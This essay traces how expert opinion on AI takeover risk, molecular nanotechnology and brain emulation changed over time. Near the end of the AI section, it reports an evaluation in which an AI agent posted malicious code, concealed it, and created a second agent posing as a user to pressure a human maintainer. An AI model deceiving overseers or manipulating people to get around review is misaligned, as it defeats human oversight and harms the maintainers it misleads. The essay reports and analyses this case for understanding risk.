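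The report gives very little argument for its verdict. The co-chairs did not say which step of the case for an explosion the panel rejected, how many members rejected it, or what probability they had in mind. They recommended "sharing the rationale for the overall comfort of scientists" but did not give that rationale. The closest they came was the remark about disappointing progress, which is a reason to expect superintelligence late but doesn't suggest it would be safe. Telling the public that an event is unlikely is also awkward when some members think nobody has defined it properly.

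In the panel's defence, this was an interim summary, and the burden of proof lay with those predicting something unprecedented. Experienced researchers may also have a sound sense of what is feasible that they cannot write down. But readers not already inclined to trust them would have learned little about why they were unworried. Horvitz told *The New York Times* that the society felt obliged to make some kind of statement "given the rising voice of the technorati", so reassurance was part of the purpose from the start.

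The panel was more specific about nearer problems. A second subgroup worried that criminals or hostile governments might build malicious software that studied people over long periods and then acted in secret. It called for research on defenses before anyone built such software, and for work on privacy and on systems that could explain their reasoning. A third discussed who would be liable when an autonomous system caused harm, and how people would respond to machines that appeared to care about them. Mitchell said he went into the meeting thinking the predictions of the futurists Bill Joy and Ray Kurzweil were far off. He came out wanting to speak up about the data that companies and governments were collecting on people's private lives.

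At least one member dissented from the "overall skepticism" on the main question. David McAllester, the chief academic officer of a computer science institute in Chicago, told Fortnow that machines would definitely out-think people eventually and might do so within a couple of decades. He expected computers to become easy to talk to first, and later to set off an "AI chain reaction" by improving themselves.

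### Etzioni's survey and the argument over it

Etzioni tried to put numbers on expert opinion in 2016. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* explains how it worked. AAAI sent a single anonymous question to 193 of its fellows, whom it elects for sustained contributions to the field. The question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when they thought "we will achieve" it. Eighty replied, or 41%:

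- None expected it in the next 10 years.
- 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years.
- 67.5% expected it in more than 25 years.
- 25% answered "never".

Etzioni regarded anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that experts did not see superintelligence as a threat. He was disputing Bostrom's use of surveys such as *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), in which the median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

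Within six weeks, the political scientist Allan Dafoe and the AI researcher Stuart Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had not asked anyone whether AI was a threat. Bostrom had asked about this in a survey of the hundred most-cited AI researchers, and more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level machines would be bad for humanity on balance, or catastrophic. Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years" to Etzioni's question, and was surprised to be counted among the unworried. He and Dafoe wrote that, by the same logic, people should ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change.

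They were right on the central point, since an expected arrival date does not measure danger. They were less convincing when they called the two sets of results "entirely consistent". Etzioni's categories were so broad that almost any earlier survey would have agreed with them, and he had asked about superintelligence, not human-level machines. They also suggested that his headline could have been that 75% of experts think superintelligent AI is "inevitable", but those respondents had only said they expected it. And they passed over the quarter of respondents who answered "never", a sizeable group of eminent researchers who rejected one of the first premises of the case. Dafoe's byline gave only his post at Yale, but he was also a research associate of Bostrom's institute, as FHI noted in announcing the article, though this does not affect whether the argument was sound.

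Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He maintained that scientists should judge the risk from data, and said "time will tell" on the remaining differences. He did not defend the inference from "more than 25 years" to "no threat".

Etzioni later did something more useful by listing the developments that ought to worry people. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a reader's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives them as fully self-driving cars, AI doctors, programs that formulate their own learning problems, and success in limited versions of the Turing test. He thought that a machine passing the full test would come too late to serve as a warning. Naming these signs in advance made his view much easier to test than the panel's.

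### Selman's explanation of the change

In his slides, Selman recalled that the 2009 panel had seen "no high urgency for immediate action" and had found warnings from outside the field too alarmist. By the time of the slides, about five years later, he saw a change of sentiment among "a good fraction of AI researchers", who thought progress was accelerating dramatically.

Selman's main explanation was that machine perception had finally started to work. This made decades of earlier research usable, because engineers could connect a system that recognised what was in front of it to existing methods for planning, reasoning and decision-making. He expected the combination to be a "game changer".

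The improvement came from deep learning, which trains large networks of simple artificial neurons on examples. The core ideas dated from the mid-1980s, but they needed several orders of magnitude more data and computing power to work well. Selman admitted that researchers had not foreseen this and that many had moved away from neural networks. He thought this supported the view, which he credited to Moravec, that hardware was the main obstacle.

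This admission is fairly damaging for the specialists. They had been wrong about the direction of their own field, and a crude argument from the price of computing had predicted it better than their experience had. Deep learning also weakened Van den Bussche's objection, because engineers could train a network to recognise a face without first understanding how people do it.

Selman was still unsure whether machines would acquire common sense. He cited Etzioni's example of a large ball that crashes through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam", where the reader has to work out whether "it" means the ball or the table. He also found no agreement on what to do. He thought researchers might agree to ban lethal autonomous drones, but that restricting the underlying technology would be much harder. He preferred built-in safeguards, such as provable limits on a system's behaviour or a separate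 program to monitor it. His account is one insider's impression and includes no survey, but he had helped to write the earlier verdict and had no obvious reason to exaggerate its failure.

### From the 2023 statement to the Hinton Lectures

In 2009, leaders in AI research advised scientists to reassure the public about AI. But in May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks helped make deep learning possible, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

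The people building the most advanced systems have since become more vocal. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of the leading companies signed a statement in July 2026 asking the American government to help build the means of slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary. A person could sign it without believing that the danger had already arrived.

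Paul Christiano, who helped develop the standard method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by saying that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and people would be no more able to stop them than an ordinary citizen could stop the US military. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that Christiano put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He put the risk for the next year at about 10%, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.

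Christiano had worked on the control of advanced AI for many years, so he is not a converted sceptic. But his sense of how soon the danger might come did change, and he said the previous three to six months had been "extremely alarming". Hinton is a better example of a changed mind. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports Hinton's admission that throughout his career he and his peers had assumed it would be good if neural networks became more intelligent than people. He now thinks superintelligence is closer than he had believed, and that nobody knows how to keep it under control.

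The prominent converts are only part of the profession, but the newest survey suggests wider unease. More than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). Some may want a slowdown because of jobs, misinformation or the power of a few companies, so the result doesn't show how many expect an AI takeover.

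### Those who still doubt it

Other surveys suggest less alarm among researchers. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reports a survey from June and July 2024 with 4,260 usable responses from researchers who had published AI papers. Asked an open question about the one thing that worried them most, only about 3% named existential risk. The paper also cites a survey of 475 AAAI members, most of whom doubted that larger versions of current systems would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine as versatile as a person.

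Much of the apparent conflict between these results and a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts comes from differences in the questions asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) includes the survey's figures.

| Survey | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | How likely is AI to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment? | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
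| O'Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | What one thing most worries you about AI? | Malicious use 10.6%, alignment and control 4.0%, existential risk 3.4% |
| AAAI members | Will scaling up current approaches produce AGI? | 76% "unlikely" or "very unlikely" |

Someone who sees a 5% chance of extinction could easily worry more about misinformation, which is already here. The 3% figure therefore reflects what researchers worry about most, not how many of them think a catastrophe is possible. In the same survey, 51% agreed that AGI was inevitable, and 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

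Both surveys have weaknesses. O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts is an organisation focused on existential risk, and that asking for a probability hides how uncertain people are. Thomas Dietterich, a member of the 2009 panel, also criticised the AI Impacts survey's framing in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. But O'Donovan and colleagues have a position too, since they call their result a "corrective" to speculation about long-term risks. Only about 5% of the people they invited completed their survey. It also dates from the summer of 2024, so it cannot show whether researchers found the events of 2026 as alarming as Christiano did.

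*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the fullest recent case for doubt. They think AI is important and compare it to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to reorganise the work around it. They expect AI to take decades too, above all in fields where mistakes are dangerous. They also argue that intelligence alone does not give a system power, because it can act only through the access people give it. People can restrict that access, monitor the system and build in fail-safes, as they do with other hazardous machinery.

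Narayanan and Kapoor also address the fear that a machine will pursue a badly worded goal to disaster. They argue that a system which misread its instructions so crudely would fail at small jobs long before anyone trusted it with large ones. This is a good answer to the simplest version of the fear, but a weaker one to the version that worried Yudkowsky and colleagues, in which the machine understands its instructions and follows them until it is strong enough to disobey them. The slow pace of adoption in hospitals and banks is also less reassuring if the danger arises inside AI companies, which can use their own systems as soon as they build them.

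Still, the sceptics of the 2020s have a much better case than the one the panel published in 2009. They say which steps in the argument they reject, and they can cite the history of earlier technologies. Their case also no longer depends on AI progress being disappointing.

### Old arguments or new systems?

The timing suggests that new systems changed more minds than the arguments did. Wiener's warning had been in print since 1960 and Good's since 1965, and the panel considered the idea of an intelligence explosion but was not persuaded. When Selman explained the later change, he listed perception, deep learning, data and commercial investment, and did not mention any books.

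But better perception is not frightening in itself, since nothing about a program that recognises cats suggests that it would resist being switched off. To conclude that the new systems might lead to danger, researchers also needed the premises about goals and interference, which the early thinkers had already supplied. Hinton told his Toronto audience that "being intelligent and wanting what we want" are very different things, which is close to the claim that Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis. The early thinkers had argued that people might lose control of machines if the machines became capable enough. Because of the new systems, many researchers came to think they might live to see such machines.

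More recent forecasts fit this explanation. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts put the risk of a deadly global catastrophe caused by AI about five times higher if progress is rapid than if it is slow. O'Donovan and colleagues similarly found that researchers who thought AGI inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% versus 1%) and less likely to name hype (2% versus 10%). Neither result proves that beliefs about progress cause the worry, since people who already fear AI may be more inclined to expect rapid progress.

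Some of the shift may have come from new researchers joining the field rather than from anyone changing their mind. The field grew enormously after 2012, and many of the researchers surveyed in 2023 had joined when neural networks already worked, so they had never shared the disappointments that made the panel so calm.

If the converts were persuaded mainly by what machines could do, their agreement is good evidence that powerful machines are coming but weaker evidence that they will be dangerous. Watching neural networks improve taught researchers much less about what such machines would try to do. Christiano's main example in Toronto was closer to that question. During a safety evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code to complete a task, and a human maintainer stood in its way. The agent hid what it had done and created a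 second agent, which posed as an ordinary user and pressed the maintainer to accept the code. The agent treated human oversight as an obstacle, as Omohundro had predicted in 2008, but it was pursuing a task that people had set, so the case does not show a machine with lasting aims of its own.

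## Molecular nanotechnology and the chemists who rejected it

Many AI researchers changed their minds once they saw impressive machines. The chemists and physicists who judged molecular nanotechnology had only calculations to go on, because nobody had built an assembler or knew how to, and most of them dismissed the idea. The best known, Richard Smalley, who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes (hollow carbon molecules), said that Eric Drexler's assemblers were physically impossible.

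### Drexler's argument

Drexler begins *Engines of Creation 2.0*, a later edition of his 1986 book, with the thought that all technology depends on arranging atoms. People have progressed from chipping flint to machining aluminium, but in his view their methods are still primitive. His case that they could do far better has four steps:

1. Living cells already contain machines the size of molecules, and some of them build things according to instructions.
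2. Physical law does not restrict such machines to the soft materials that evolution happened to use. Engineers could make stiffer ones and program them.
3. A programmable assembler could build another assembler.
4. Machines that copy themselves multiply quickly, so whatever they can make becomes cheap. That includes weapons.

Cells contain molecular machines. The ribosome, for example, reads a strand of RNA and joins amino acids into a protein in the order the RNA specifies. In 1981 Drexler argued in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that people would learn to design proteins, and that this "will open a path to the fabrication of devices to complex atomic specifications" (quoted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a 2004 survey by his allies Freitas and Merkle). Protein machines would be the first tools, and people would use them to build better ones from harder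 materials.

To copy itself, an assembler would need an arm, chemicals for material and energy, a long molecule whose bumps encode instructions like the holes in a punched tape, and a reader to turn the bumps into movements of the arm. If the tape described how to build all of these parts, and the machine could also copy the tape, it could make a second assembler. Drexler expected the work to go quickly because an assembler's arm would be about fifty million times shorter than a human arm, and so could move back and forth about fifty million times as often.

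As Freitas and Merkle point out, Drexler wrote that assemblers "will not be able to build everything that could exist", although critics often accused him of promising a machine that could make anything. Freitas and Merkle concede that the phrase "universal assembler" appears in one of his section headings.

### Exploratory engineering and *Nanosystems*

Engineers ordinarily design things that existing tools can make. Drexler asked what future tools could make within known physical law, and called this exploratory engineering. Since nobody can test the designs, the engineer sticks to well-understood physics and leaves wide margins for error. The designs need not be the best possible, because if a clumsy machine would work according to conservative calculations, machines at least that good are possible.

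Drexler compared his studies to work on spaceflight before Sputnik and calculations about nuclear chain reactions before the Manhattan Project. These comparisons are flattering because people remember the calculations that led to working technology. His method can show that a machine would work once it existed, but someone still has to find a way to build the first one, and every intermediate tool has to work too.

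*Engines of Creation* was a popular book with few calculations. *Nanosystems* (1992), which grew out of Drexler's doctoral thesis at MIT, supplied them. It also replaced free-floating assemblers with a desktop factory. Small organic molecules would enter in solution, and machines would sort and orient them. Ten stages of progressively larger machines would then join small parts into larger ones. As Freitas and Merkle describe it, the factory would take roughly an hour to make a product weighing about a kilogram and measuring about 20 centimetres.

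The central process is mechanosynthesis, in which a machine pushes reactive molecules together at a chosen spot, whereas in ordinary chemistry molecules drift in a liquid until they collide. Drexler designed an arm of four million atoms that would make about a million placements a second. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, so assembling a kilogram in an hour, one atom per placement, would take about 14 million billion arms. If made of carbon, those arms would weigh about a gram in total, excluding their supports, power and controls. This is why Drexler expected factories built from such arms to be enormously productive.

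He also estimated how often random motion from heat would cause errors at this scale. A sensor ten nanometres across, measuring a force of ten piconewtons, would give a wrong reading 0.2% of the time at room temperature and 16% at about 700°C. Figures like these gave critics specific claims to dispute. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson thought that little in the book was likely to be very wrong, but complained that several of Drexler's other books go well beyond physical science. Since Hanson is not a chemist, his praise is better evidence that the book was serious work than that its chemistry was right.

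### The arithmetic of runaway copying

The fear of "gray goo" goes back to *Engines of Creation* (1986), in which Drexler warned that tough artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) was the first systematic attempt to quantify the danger. ("Ecophagy" means eating the ecosystem.) Freitas worked for Zyvex, a company that intended to build Drexler's assembler, so he took it for granted that such machines were possible.

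He started with one replicator of about 70 million atoms, which would weigh m = 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg. The carbon in all living things would be enough for a final mass M of about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg. The number of doublings needed to get from one to the other is

n = log₂(M/m) ≈ 109

The time this takes depends on how long each copy takes to make. Freitas thought 100 seconds was a reasonable minimum for a simple replicator, while Drexler had calculated that a manufacturing system would take about 1,000 seconds to produce its own mass.

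| Doublings | Total mass of replicators | Time at 100 seconds per copy | Time at 1,000 seconds per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 0.1 milligrams | 1 hour | 10 hours |
| 60 | 2 kilograms | 1 hour 40 minutes | 17 hours |
| 90 | 2 million tonnes | 2 hours 30 minutes | 25 hours |
| 109 | 1 trillion tonnes, using nearly all the carbon in living things | 3 hours | 30 hours |

Freitas's own total was a little over two hours, because he assumed that each finished part of a half-built machine would start work at once. In either calculation, more than half the time passes before there is enough goo to fill a bucket, and people might not notice it until it was too late.

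But the same arithmetic applies to bacteria. The fastest divide every 15 to 20 minutes, and at that rate one cell's descendants would use up the biosphere in little more than a day. They don't, because they run out of food, get too hot or too cold, and can digest only certain things. The limits on growth matter more than the doubling time, and Freitas went through the possible limits.

The designs in *Nanosystems* used eight chemical elements. Sulphur was the scarcest relative to what the machines needed, and waiting for enough of it could make copying up to 41 times slower. A designer could probably avoid some shortages by choosing other materials. The machines could not consume the planet itself, because ordinary rock contains far too little energy to run them.

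**Energy.** Replicators would have to use living matter as both fuel and raw material. Diamond stores more chemical energy than the same volume of wood or protein, so replicators made of diamond-like material might be unable to turn all the matter they consumed into copies of themselves. This limit would offer little protection, because the rest would be left as carbon dioxide and lifeless sludge.

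Replicators carried by the wind from a single site would take about a month to spread round the world. Someone who released them at a million evenly spaced sites could cut this to 40 minutes. Distance would therefore hinder an accidental release but not a well-organised attack.

**Heat.** Freitas thought waste heat was a tighter limit. He assumed that making a kilogram of replicators would release about 100 megajoules. Multiplied by the mass of all living things, about 5 × 10¹⁵ kg, this comes to 5 × 10²³ joules. The Earth gets rid of heat by radiating it into space, and it radiates more when it is warmer. In Freitas's model, 4°C of warming allows it to shed an extra 10¹⁶ watts or so. The time required is then

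5 × 10²³ J ÷ 10¹⁶ W = 5 × 10⁷ seconds

or about 20 months. Replicators in more of a hurry would heat the planet further and be easier to detect. If they let the average surface temperature rise to 27°C, for instance, heat would begin to hold them back at about 50 million tonnes. Seventeen doublings would remain, and these would take about seven months instead of half an hour.

Freitas concluded that people who kept watch would have time to respond, and that such machines were "highly unlikely to arise solely by accident". He thought the greatest near-term risk might come from simpler replicators that consumed a single uniform material, such as the asphalt or tyre rubber found on roads.

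Members of the Extropians' mailing list, who were not hostile to the subject, found weaknesses in this within weeks. Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, thanked Freitas for bringing hard numbers to a debate that had lacked them. But he saw a mismatch between the defenders, whose machines would check every cell on the planet, and the attackers, whose machines "can't manage to operate even as efficiently as green plants". Yudkowsky (2000), in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, agreed. Bradbury (2000), under the same heading, replied that existing sensors could already detect very small hot spots, so the defence did not need to be so sophisticated.

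Finney's point is good because the 20-month figure depends almost entirely on the assumed 100 megajoules per kilogram. At 10 megajoules per kilogram, the time falls to two months. Drexler had calculated that 0.1 megajoules per kilogram might be possible in theory, and at that level the last doubling could take about 15 minutes without boiling the oceans. Freitas had already noted that nobody had a design that efficient, which was true, but there was no working design at any efficiency.

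### Drexler's retreat from gray goo

*Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, a 2004 paper by Drexler and Chris Phoenix, argued that molecular manufacturing did not need small machines that copy themselves, and that factories under outside control would be simpler and more efficient. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) described such a factory as a bulky machine with a fan and small rubber feet, no more mobile than a desktop printer. On this argument, nobody would have a reason to do the difficult engineering needed for a runaway replicator, and Drexler called the scenario "an obsolete distraction".

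His point was about incentives, and he did not say that it was impossible. The point works much better against accidents than against malice. A factory that can make another factory still allows production to double repeatedly, so a government could arm itself very quickly. Drexler said as much, and thought the chief danger was what people would deliberately do with the technology. Bostrom had already ranked deliberate misuse well above accidents in 2002.

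Drexler also regretted the name "grey goo". He thought fewer people would have heard of the scenario if he had called it "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication". By then the scenario had done much to turn other scientists against him.

### The dispute with Smalley

Smalley had been an admirer of Drexler. He read *Engines of Creation* in 1991 and said it got him started in nanotechnology. *Apostolic Succession* (Toumey 2005), an anthropologist's study of the field's origins, reports that Smalley used to give copies of Drexler's books to influential people at his university, Rice.

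In September 2001 Smalley published two objections to assemblers in *Scientific American*. The first was the "fat fingers" problem. An assembler would need many tiny fingers to control all the atoms in a chemical reaction, but the fingers would also be made of atoms, and that many would not fit in so small a space. The second was the "sticky fingers" problem. A finger that bonded to an atom firmly enough to carry it might be unable to let go.

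Drexler replied in April 2003 with an open letter. Baum (2003) printed it in *Nanotechnology*, a feature in *Chemical & Engineering News*, along with the three letters that followed. Drexler said that he had never proposed fingers. He said an assembler would position whole reactive molecules and let their atoms react normally, and that enzymes and ribosomes already built things this way without fingers.

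Smalley took this as a concession and raised new objections. He agreed that assemblers could do precise chemistry if they worked like enzymes, but asked where the enzymes would come from and how a machine would replace damaged ones. His main objection was that enzymes work in water, so they can't build anything that is unstable in water. Biology makes wood, flesh and bone, but not steel, copper or silicon crystals. Smalley argued that an assembler that used water would have the same limits as living things, while one that didn't would need "a vast area of chemistry that has eluded us for centuries".

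Drexler chose the dry version, and wrote that his factories would contain no enzymes or living cells. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring molecules together, and groups of atoms fixed next to the reaction site could do the job that water does around an enzyme. Holding molecules in place would also prevent most unwanted reactions, because the wrong molecules would never meet. Chemists already made metals, semiconductors and diamond without enzymes, so he saw no reason why machines could not do the same while positioning molecules more precisely. To build such factories, he suggested starting with molecular machines that work in solution, then using them to build machines with more control.

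In his last letter, Smalley accused Drexler of abandoning their discussion of real chemistry. He argued that pushing two molecules together would usually produce some reaction, but seldom the one you wanted, just as you cannot make a boy and a girl fall in love by pushing them together. He had seen no convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably. Controlling so many atoms, he said, would take something like an enzyme, and any enzyme-like tool would need a liquid. He also told Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children." He had been reading essays by Houston schoolchildren, nearly half of whom assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible, and most of the children were deeply worried.

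Drexler was right that Smalley's objection about fingers attacked a design Drexler had not proposed, and Smalley largely dropped it once challenged. Smalley was also wrong that enzyme-like tools must work in water. *Is the Revolution Real?*, a reply from Drexler's own organisation, the Foresight Institute, pointed out that chemists had shown in 1984 that many enzymes can work in organic solvents with little or no water, and that some can work on vapours with no liquid. These findings don't show that such tools could make steel or diamond, and the enzymes in those experiments had come from living cells.

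Neither man settled the harder question about the list of reactions. Smalley gave no reason why the list had to be short. He never addressed the calculations in *Nanosystems*, and he treated Drexler's failure to provide "a working strategy" as a sign that no strategy existed. Drexler described the general conditions for a reliable reaction but did not list enough reactions to build a machine. The Foresight Institute offered one detailed example, a calculation by the computer scientist Ralph Merkle and a colleague of how a tool could press a carbon atom onto a diamond surface, twist by 90 degrees to break one bond and pull away to break another. The calculation covered a single step, and a factory would need many different steps, each of which would have to work almost every time.

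A few experiments showed that people could guide some chemistry mechanically, without enzymes or water. The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), a review of American nanotechnology research, mentions a team that used the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope to drive every step of a simple organic reaction. In 2004 an Australian project placed single phosphorus atoms at chosen positions in a silicon crystal. But this work was very slow and required extremely clean, flat surfaces and an atomically sharp needle.

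### Richard Jones and the wrong lesson from biology

The British physicist Richard Jones, who wrote *Soft Machines*, did not think that assemblers broke any law of physics, and he thought people underestimated how original Drexler had been. He objected to how Drexler reasoned from cells to factories, and summarised his criticism in a comment on the website of the journal *The New Atlantis*. Drexler had looked at ribosomes and molecular motors and imagined scaled-down versions of ordinary machines, with cogs and gears. Jones replied that biological machines run on quite different principles, because physics in water at that scale is so unlike the physics of everyday objects.

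Water molecules strike a protein constantly and hard enough to bend it, while the air molecules that hit an everyday gear have no noticeable effect. At the protein's scale, water also acts as thick as treacle, and surfaces stick to each other. Cells have evolved machines that exploit these conditions, whereas a rigid gearbox of that size would have to resist them. The cell's machines are floppy, change shape as they work, and rely on random motion to bring their parts together.

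Drexler could answer that his factory would be dry inside, so the behaviour of water would not matter. Thermal motion would remain, but he had allowed for it by making the parts stiff. This answer may well be right, but it gives up much of the support that biology provided. The ribosome proves that soft, wet machines can build things to order, but it is weak evidence about hard, dry ones, for which he had only calculations. This objection resembles Smalley's demand that Drexler choose between water and an unknown chemistry, but it doesn't depend on any false claim about enzymes.

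It also leaves open the possibility that someone will eventually build such machines. Jones thought that chemistry with scanning microscopes had so far been harder and less useful than people had expected, while work with DNA and self-assembly was doing well. Drexler had also suggested that approach in his early writing, and he later returned to it. *Nanotechnology* (1995), an online notebook that its author revised in July 2026, reaches much the same view, although *Engines of Creation* had once convinced the author. The notebook now says that even the people the book inspired have ended up with technology that is "wet, stochastic and dirty".

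### Joy's essay and the money for nanotechnology

Much of the hostility to Drexler was unrelated to the technical objections about fingers, water and thermal motion. In April 2000 Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, published an essay in *Wired* called *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*. He argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology were dangerous in a way that nuclear weapons were not, because their products might copy themselves and small groups might be able to make them without rare materials or large plants. He proposed that people give up the most dangerous lines of research, which he called relinquishment. Joy was a respected engineer with no history of interest in cryonics or uploading, so readers who would never have opened *Engines of Creation* took notice.

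Drexler's allies disagreed with Joy's remedy. Freitas and Merkle argued that a ban would fail and would mainly hold up the responsible people who might otherwise develop defences. But scientists who wanted public money for nanotechnology had a more immediate problem, because Joy, a famous computer scientist, was telling the public that nanotechnology might kill everyone. His warning came three months after President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a large federal research programme, in January 2000.

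Drexler believed that the Initiative's leaders responded by declaring molecular manufacturing impossible, so that nobody would need to fear it. He had an obvious interest in this explanation, but other evidence supports part of it. Baum, who took neither side, wrote that Smalley thought speculation about the dangers threatened public support for the field. Smalley himself had said, "We should not let this fuzzy-minded nightmare dream scare us away from nanotechnology." He was a leading advocate of the programme, which funded his research, according to the Foresight Institute. This doesn't make his chemistry wrong, but it makes his certainty weaker evidence than that of someone with nothing at stake. The same applies to Drexler, whose reputation rested on assemblers.

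Researchers in the field kept their distance from Drexler well before Joy's essay. MIT Technology Review's *Moses of the Nanoworld* (1999) describes a Foresight conference where prominent scientists presented their work but largely ignored the ideas of Drexler, their host. He told them over lunch that there was "no controversy" about who was right. His links with cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them later, put some of them off. He sat on the scientific advisory board of a cryonics organisation, and Merkle was one of its directors. Merkle also explained, in words a critic of Drexler might have used, why computer scientists liked assemblers more than chemists did: "You can do it on a computer."

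In the following years, Toumey asked several leaders of the field about Drexler. Don Eigler, the first person to move single atoms with a microscope, said that every practising scientist he knew thought Drexler's contributions were "wrong at best, dangerous at worse". Stan Williams said he had spent a huge amount of energy distancing himself from Drexler, and had called his laboratory at Hewlett-Packard "Quantum Science Research" to avoid the word "nanotechnology". Eigler's remark is an expert's opinion about the science, though he gave no reasons in the part that Toumey quotes. Williams was mostly describing the trouble the association caused him. The philosopher Huw Price calls a subject like this a reputation trap, because scientists avoid it and the evidence goes unexamined.

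Not everyone rejected Drexler's ideas. The protein designer Carl Pabo told Toumey that Drexler's 1981 article was a key source of his motivation, and a biochemist in Dortmund cited it nine times in seven years. Both worked with biological molecules, the part of Drexler's programme that Jones also thought most promising.

### The National Research Council's verdict

Drexler had asked for an independent scientific review, and in 2003 Congress nearly ordered one. An early version of the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act called for a study of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. According to a 2004 article in *The New Atlantis*, the final version called only for a study of "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules form structures without a machine to place them. Chemists already did this routinely, so the study was bound to find it feasible. An official of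 the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade association, admitted that the group had approached Senator John McCain's staff to get the original study removed. The alliance's president denied any plot and called Drexler's ideas "comic relief". The Act still required an assessment of whether the country needed guidelines for self-replicating machines and their release into nature, as the appendix to the National Research Council's report shows.

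The study committee held a workshop in February 2005 and quickly confirmed that self-assembly was feasible. It also chose to consider the larger question of whether manufacturing systems could build complex objects with molecular precision. The committee said that Drexler's technical arguments used accepted scientific knowledge, but found them hard to evaluate because nobody had demonstrated many of the key ideas in an experiment. It concluded that the range of chemical reactions, error rates, speed and energy efficiency that such systems could eventually reach "cannot be reliably predicted at this time", and that the same was true of the best research path towards systems that would greatly outdo biology. It also concluded that people could calculate how perfect and complex the products might be, but could not predict this with confidence.

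The error rate alone could determine whether a replicator would work. Freitas's simple replicator has 70 million atoms. If a machine misplaced one atom in a billion, about 93% of its copies would be perfect. If it misplaced one in a million, each copy would contain about 70 mistakes, and essentially none would be perfect. As Drexler stressed, a machine can be designed to tolerate some faults, but nobody had measured how many there would be.

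The committee compared Drexler's work to a 1903 publication by Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, the Russian pioneer of rocket theory, and to current studies of space elevators. Tsiolkovsky turned out to be right, and nobody has built a space elevator, so the comparison was carefully neutral. The committee also noted that showing a structure would be stable "does not tell one how to build it". The philosopher Alfred Nordmann similarly asked scientists to distinguish in public between what is physically possible and what is technically feasible, as Jones reported in Soft Machines' *Against nanoethics*.

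The committee stopped well short of Smalley's claim that assemblers could not exist, but it also gave Drexler less support than he suggested. According to his summary, the committee found that his analysis addressed the major technical questions and that research in this direction deserved support. The committee did suggest some basic experiments and proof-of-principle studies, but it favoured funding only research in which investigators could produce experimental demonstrations. It also reported that most scientists and engineers in the field thought it was too early to predict what such systems could do.

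A few years later, Adam Keiper of *The New Atlantis* found that no federal money had gone to even the exploratory experiments the committee had suggested.

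## Whole-brain emulation and the doubts of neuroscientists

Unlike Drexler, who had to argue that his machines could exist, people who proposed whole-brain emulation started from a machine that does exist, the human brain. They argued that someone could map its structure and simulate it on a computer. The main doubts came from neuroscientists, who knew how little of that structure anyone could map.

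### The argument

The case has four steps:

1. The mind depends on what the brain physically does.
2. At some level of detail, coarser than single atoms, a model of the brain would behave as the brain does.
3. Scanning, modelling and computing can each improve until they reach that level.
4. Nobody needs a theory of intelligence to do any of this.

Few neuroscientists would dispute the first step. The argument depends mostly on the second, which Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) call "scale separation" in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a report from the Future of Humanity Institute. Physicists can predict how a laser behaves without following its individual atoms, because small-scale events barely disturb the large-scale pattern, but they cannot do this with turbulent water, where small eddies keep altering the large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation will not work if the brain is like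 turbulence at every scale.

The fourth step made the idea attractive to people who doubted AI. After nine years in AI research, Robin Hanson thought that designing an intelligent system from scratch might be one of the hardest tasks people face. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, compared emulation to moving a program onto a new type of computer. A programmer who knows the program's language can do this without knowing how the program works. For the brain, the "language" is the behaviour of neurons and synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal each other. So someone who agreed with John McCarthy that AI lacked ideas could still expect machines with human abilities, because emulation seemed to need mainly better instruments, bigger computers and a lot of money.

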